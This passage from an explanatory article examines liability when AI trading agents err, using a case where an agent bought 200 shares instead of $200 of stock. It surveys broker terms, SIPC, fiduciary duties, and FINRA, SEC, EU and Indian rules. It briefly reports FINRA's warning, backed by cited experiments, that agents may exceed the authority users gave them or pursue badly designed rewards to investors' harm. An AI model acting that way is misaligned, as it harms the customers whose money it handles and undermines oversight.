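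Robinhood has a much larger role in its own in-app agents. The version of its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the agent before release describes another company's language model combined with Robinhood's tools, skills and memory. Robinhood logged the prompts, answers, memory and actions, partly to monitor compliance. In the example, it would have had a record of both the request for $200 and the order for 200 shares.

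Even so, the testers were responsible for every trade. Robinhood said that the agent was not an investment adviser, and the company excluded liability for investment losses as far as the law allowed. Automated tasks could run as often as once a minute, and pausing one did not cancel orders the agent had already submitted. Testers also accepted responsibility for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it.

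Under another term, complaints typed into the agent's chat did not count, because the agent did not record them as complaints or pass them on. A customer who typed "you bought too many shares" would still have had to contact support separately. The terms for the public may differ from those for testers, but contacting support directly is sensible in either case.

### Why investor insurance doesn't cover the mistake

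The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) is a non-profit funded by US brokers. If a member broker fails and customers' assets are missing, SIPC covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash. According to Finder, it does not cover losses from bad investment advice.

In the example, the broker is still in business and all 200 shares are in the account, so nothing is missing. If the broker later failed and the shares disappeared, SIPC would try to restore them or their value, which at $17 a share is $3,400. It would not pay the $570 lost to the agent's mistake.

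Some of the assets that agents trade have no SIPC protection. Webull warns that SIPC doesn't protect futures accounts, and Robinhood says the same of crypto held through its crypto company. Webull has bought extra private insurance for securities accounts, but this also doesn't cover a fall in market value.

### What US brokers and advisers owe their customers

An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest and to avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. The SEC relied on adviser law in the Schwab case described earlier. Brokers have a similar but narrower duty under Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020. It applies when a broker recommends an investment or strategy to an ordinary customer, but not when the customer chooses a trade without a recommendation.

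One company can therefore owe the same person different duties in two accounts. Robinhood offers its robo-adviser through a registered investment adviser but classes the account for outside agents as self-directed. If the robo-adviser put 80% of a cautious client's money into one stock, the client could argue that the registered adviser had breached its fiduciary duty. If an outside agent did the same, Robinhood could reply that it had recommended nothing.

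Coinbase makes a similar distinction between two products. Its own AI adviser, Coinbase Advisor, is registered with the SEC and needs the customer's approval before it acts. Coinbase also offers Coinbase for Agents, which connects outside agents, and describes their output as "not investment advice". Finder notes that customers assume full responsibility for their trading with either product, so even a fiduciary's customer may struggle to recover a loss from a trade they approved.

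A company can't escape a duty just by writing that its tool gives no advice. US securities law voids contract terms that waive compliance with it, but a customer must first show that the duty applies. If an autonomous agent does give investment advice, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or a company that licenses the tool, according to Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog. They say the SEC may settle the question case by case, with years of litigation.

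Brokers have other duties even when they don't make a recommendation. They must supervise their business and keep records of customers' orders. Under the SEC's Market Access Rule, brokers with direct access to exchanges must also have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be errors. Knight Capital lacked adequate controls of this kind. But these controls are meant to catch dangerous orders, and they probably wouldn't block a customer from buying $4,000 of stock with $5,000 in the account.

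The law on market manipulation is harder to apply because it can depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it executes. If an agent repeatedly places and cancels orders, regulators may struggle to show that any person had that intent, even if a contract makes the customer responsible.

### FINRA's advice on agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, added a section on generative AI to its 2026 oversight report. The section, *GenAI*, warns that agents may exceed the authority a user gave them, that long chains of reasoning can make their actions hard to audit, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. The experiments described earlier found all three problems.

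FINRA suggests that firms formally review and approve AI tools, test them for accuracy and reliability, and keep monitoring their prompts and answers. Firms could also save the prompts and answers, record which model version they used and when, limit what agents can do, and decide where a person must check the work. If Robinhood did all this for its in-app agent, an investigator would have a good chance of finding out why it bought 200 shares.

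These suggestions create no new legal requirements, although existing rules on supervision still apply to AI (FINRA, 2025). They concern tools that brokers use in their own business, so they apply more clearly to an agent that a broker offers in its app than to one that a customer brings from another company.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, says FINRA's members are beginning to explore types of AI agents that include ones that devise strategies and execute trades. He invited firms to report how they use agents so that FINRA could develop further guidance.

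### The SEC's abandoned proposal and the questions from Congress

The SEC's 2023 proposal would have required brokers and advisers to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests first and, if it did, to eliminate or neutralise the effect, not just disclose it. Industry critics objected that its definition of technology was so broad it could cover a simple spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

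Such a rule could have helped customers whose tool steers them towards products that pay the provider more. It would have done little for the customer with 200 unwanted shares, because a model can misread a number without any conflict of interest.

In June 2026 seven House Democrats urged the SEC to revisit the issues raised by that proposal. They sent it 13 questions about agents and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had approved any of the new services, and whether it required order limits, transaction logs or a process for disputes. They also asked when a developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

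Their sixth question, whether choosing an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, matters most to customers. A clear "no" would weaken the platforms' position that the agent is entirely the customer's responsibility. When Finder published its comparison, nobody had reported a public reply from the SEC.

### The European and Indian approaches

The EU regulates algorithmic trading mainly through the firms that do it. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, these firms must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. Detailed rules also require them to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

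A person who invests their own savings through a broker is generally not an investment firm, so these duties don't apply directly to a customer's own agent. A limit on order size would have stopped the $4,000 purchase only if someone had set it low enough for that account.

India focuses more directly on ordinary investors. In a February 2025 circular, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the country's market regulator, required algorithmic orders, including those of retail customers, to carry a unique exchange identifier. Brokers must handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading. Providers of algorithms whose logic users can't see must register as research analysts. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only above a certain order rate.

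Tagging would make it much easier to study how automated accounts behave in a crash, which researchers can't determine from US crypto records. An investigator could also use the tag to prove that software placed the order for 200 shares, but would still need the original instruction to show that the customer had asked for $200.

### Crypto venues and self-run bots

FINRA's rules bind its member brokers, and most crypto exchanges are not members. Customers can therefore lose protections when they switch from shares to bitcoin, even within one app. At Robinhood, a separate company provides the crypto accounts, and under the customer agreement, customers who give third parties access do so solely at their own risk.

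Someone who writes a bot to trade their own money has no adviser to hold responsible. If the bot trades shares through a US broker, the broker must still keep records and apply its order controls. If it trades on an exchange that runs as a program on a blockchain, there may be no company that can check the order or answer a complaint.

US authorities still pursue fraud and market manipulation in crypto, as the Mirror Trading case showed. But a lawsuit against a thief or a fraudulent bot seller is a poor substitute for a limit that would have prevented the loss.

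### Who should pay for the 200 shares?

Platforms have good reasons to leave the loss with the customer. Only customers know what they wanted, and they chose the agent, funded the account and decided whether to approve each order. A promise to repay every mistake would also be easy to abuse, because customers could keep the gains from lucky mistakes and claim compensation for the others. If the stock had risen to $23, the error would have earned an extra $570, and few customers would have reported it.

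This argument is convincing if the customer saw "200 shares, $4,000" on a confirmation screen and approved it. It is much weaker if the customer had turned approvals off. The customer accepted that the agent might make mistakes, but even by watching the account, they would have seen this one only after the purchase.

The case against the platform is that it profits from trading, chooses the default settings and can check every order before it reaches the market. It could hold any order that uses more than half the account until the customer confirms it. That would have stopped this purchase at almost no cost, but it would annoy customers who often put most of a small account into one stock.

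The platform's share of the blame should also depend on what it knew. If the customer uses an outside agent, the platform might see only an order for 200 shares, which could be what the customer wanted. If the agent is the platform's own, the platform also has the customer's instruction. A simple program could compare an instruction to spend $200 with a $4,000 order, so a platform that turned approvals off without adding such a check would have a weak defence. No simple program could check an order against a vague request such as "buy promising companies".

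The developer shaped how the model interprets numbers, and only the developer can correct a flaw in the model for all its users. But the platform may have caused the confusion. If its order tool has a box labelled "amount" that expects a number of shares, a model placing a $200 order could easily enter 200. An investigator could rerun the saved request with a clearer label. If the mistake disappears, the platform should improve its tool, even if the developer could also have made the model more careful.

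The $570 loss is also too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so the platform's terms will usually decide who pays. A platform could instead repay documented mistakes by its own agents, as long as the order clearly contradicts the saved instruction. If 1% of 150,000 customers each had one $570 claim a year, this would cost about $855,000, a tiny fraction of what Robinhood earns from trading. If mistakes proved more common or more expensive, the platform would have a strong reason to prevent them.
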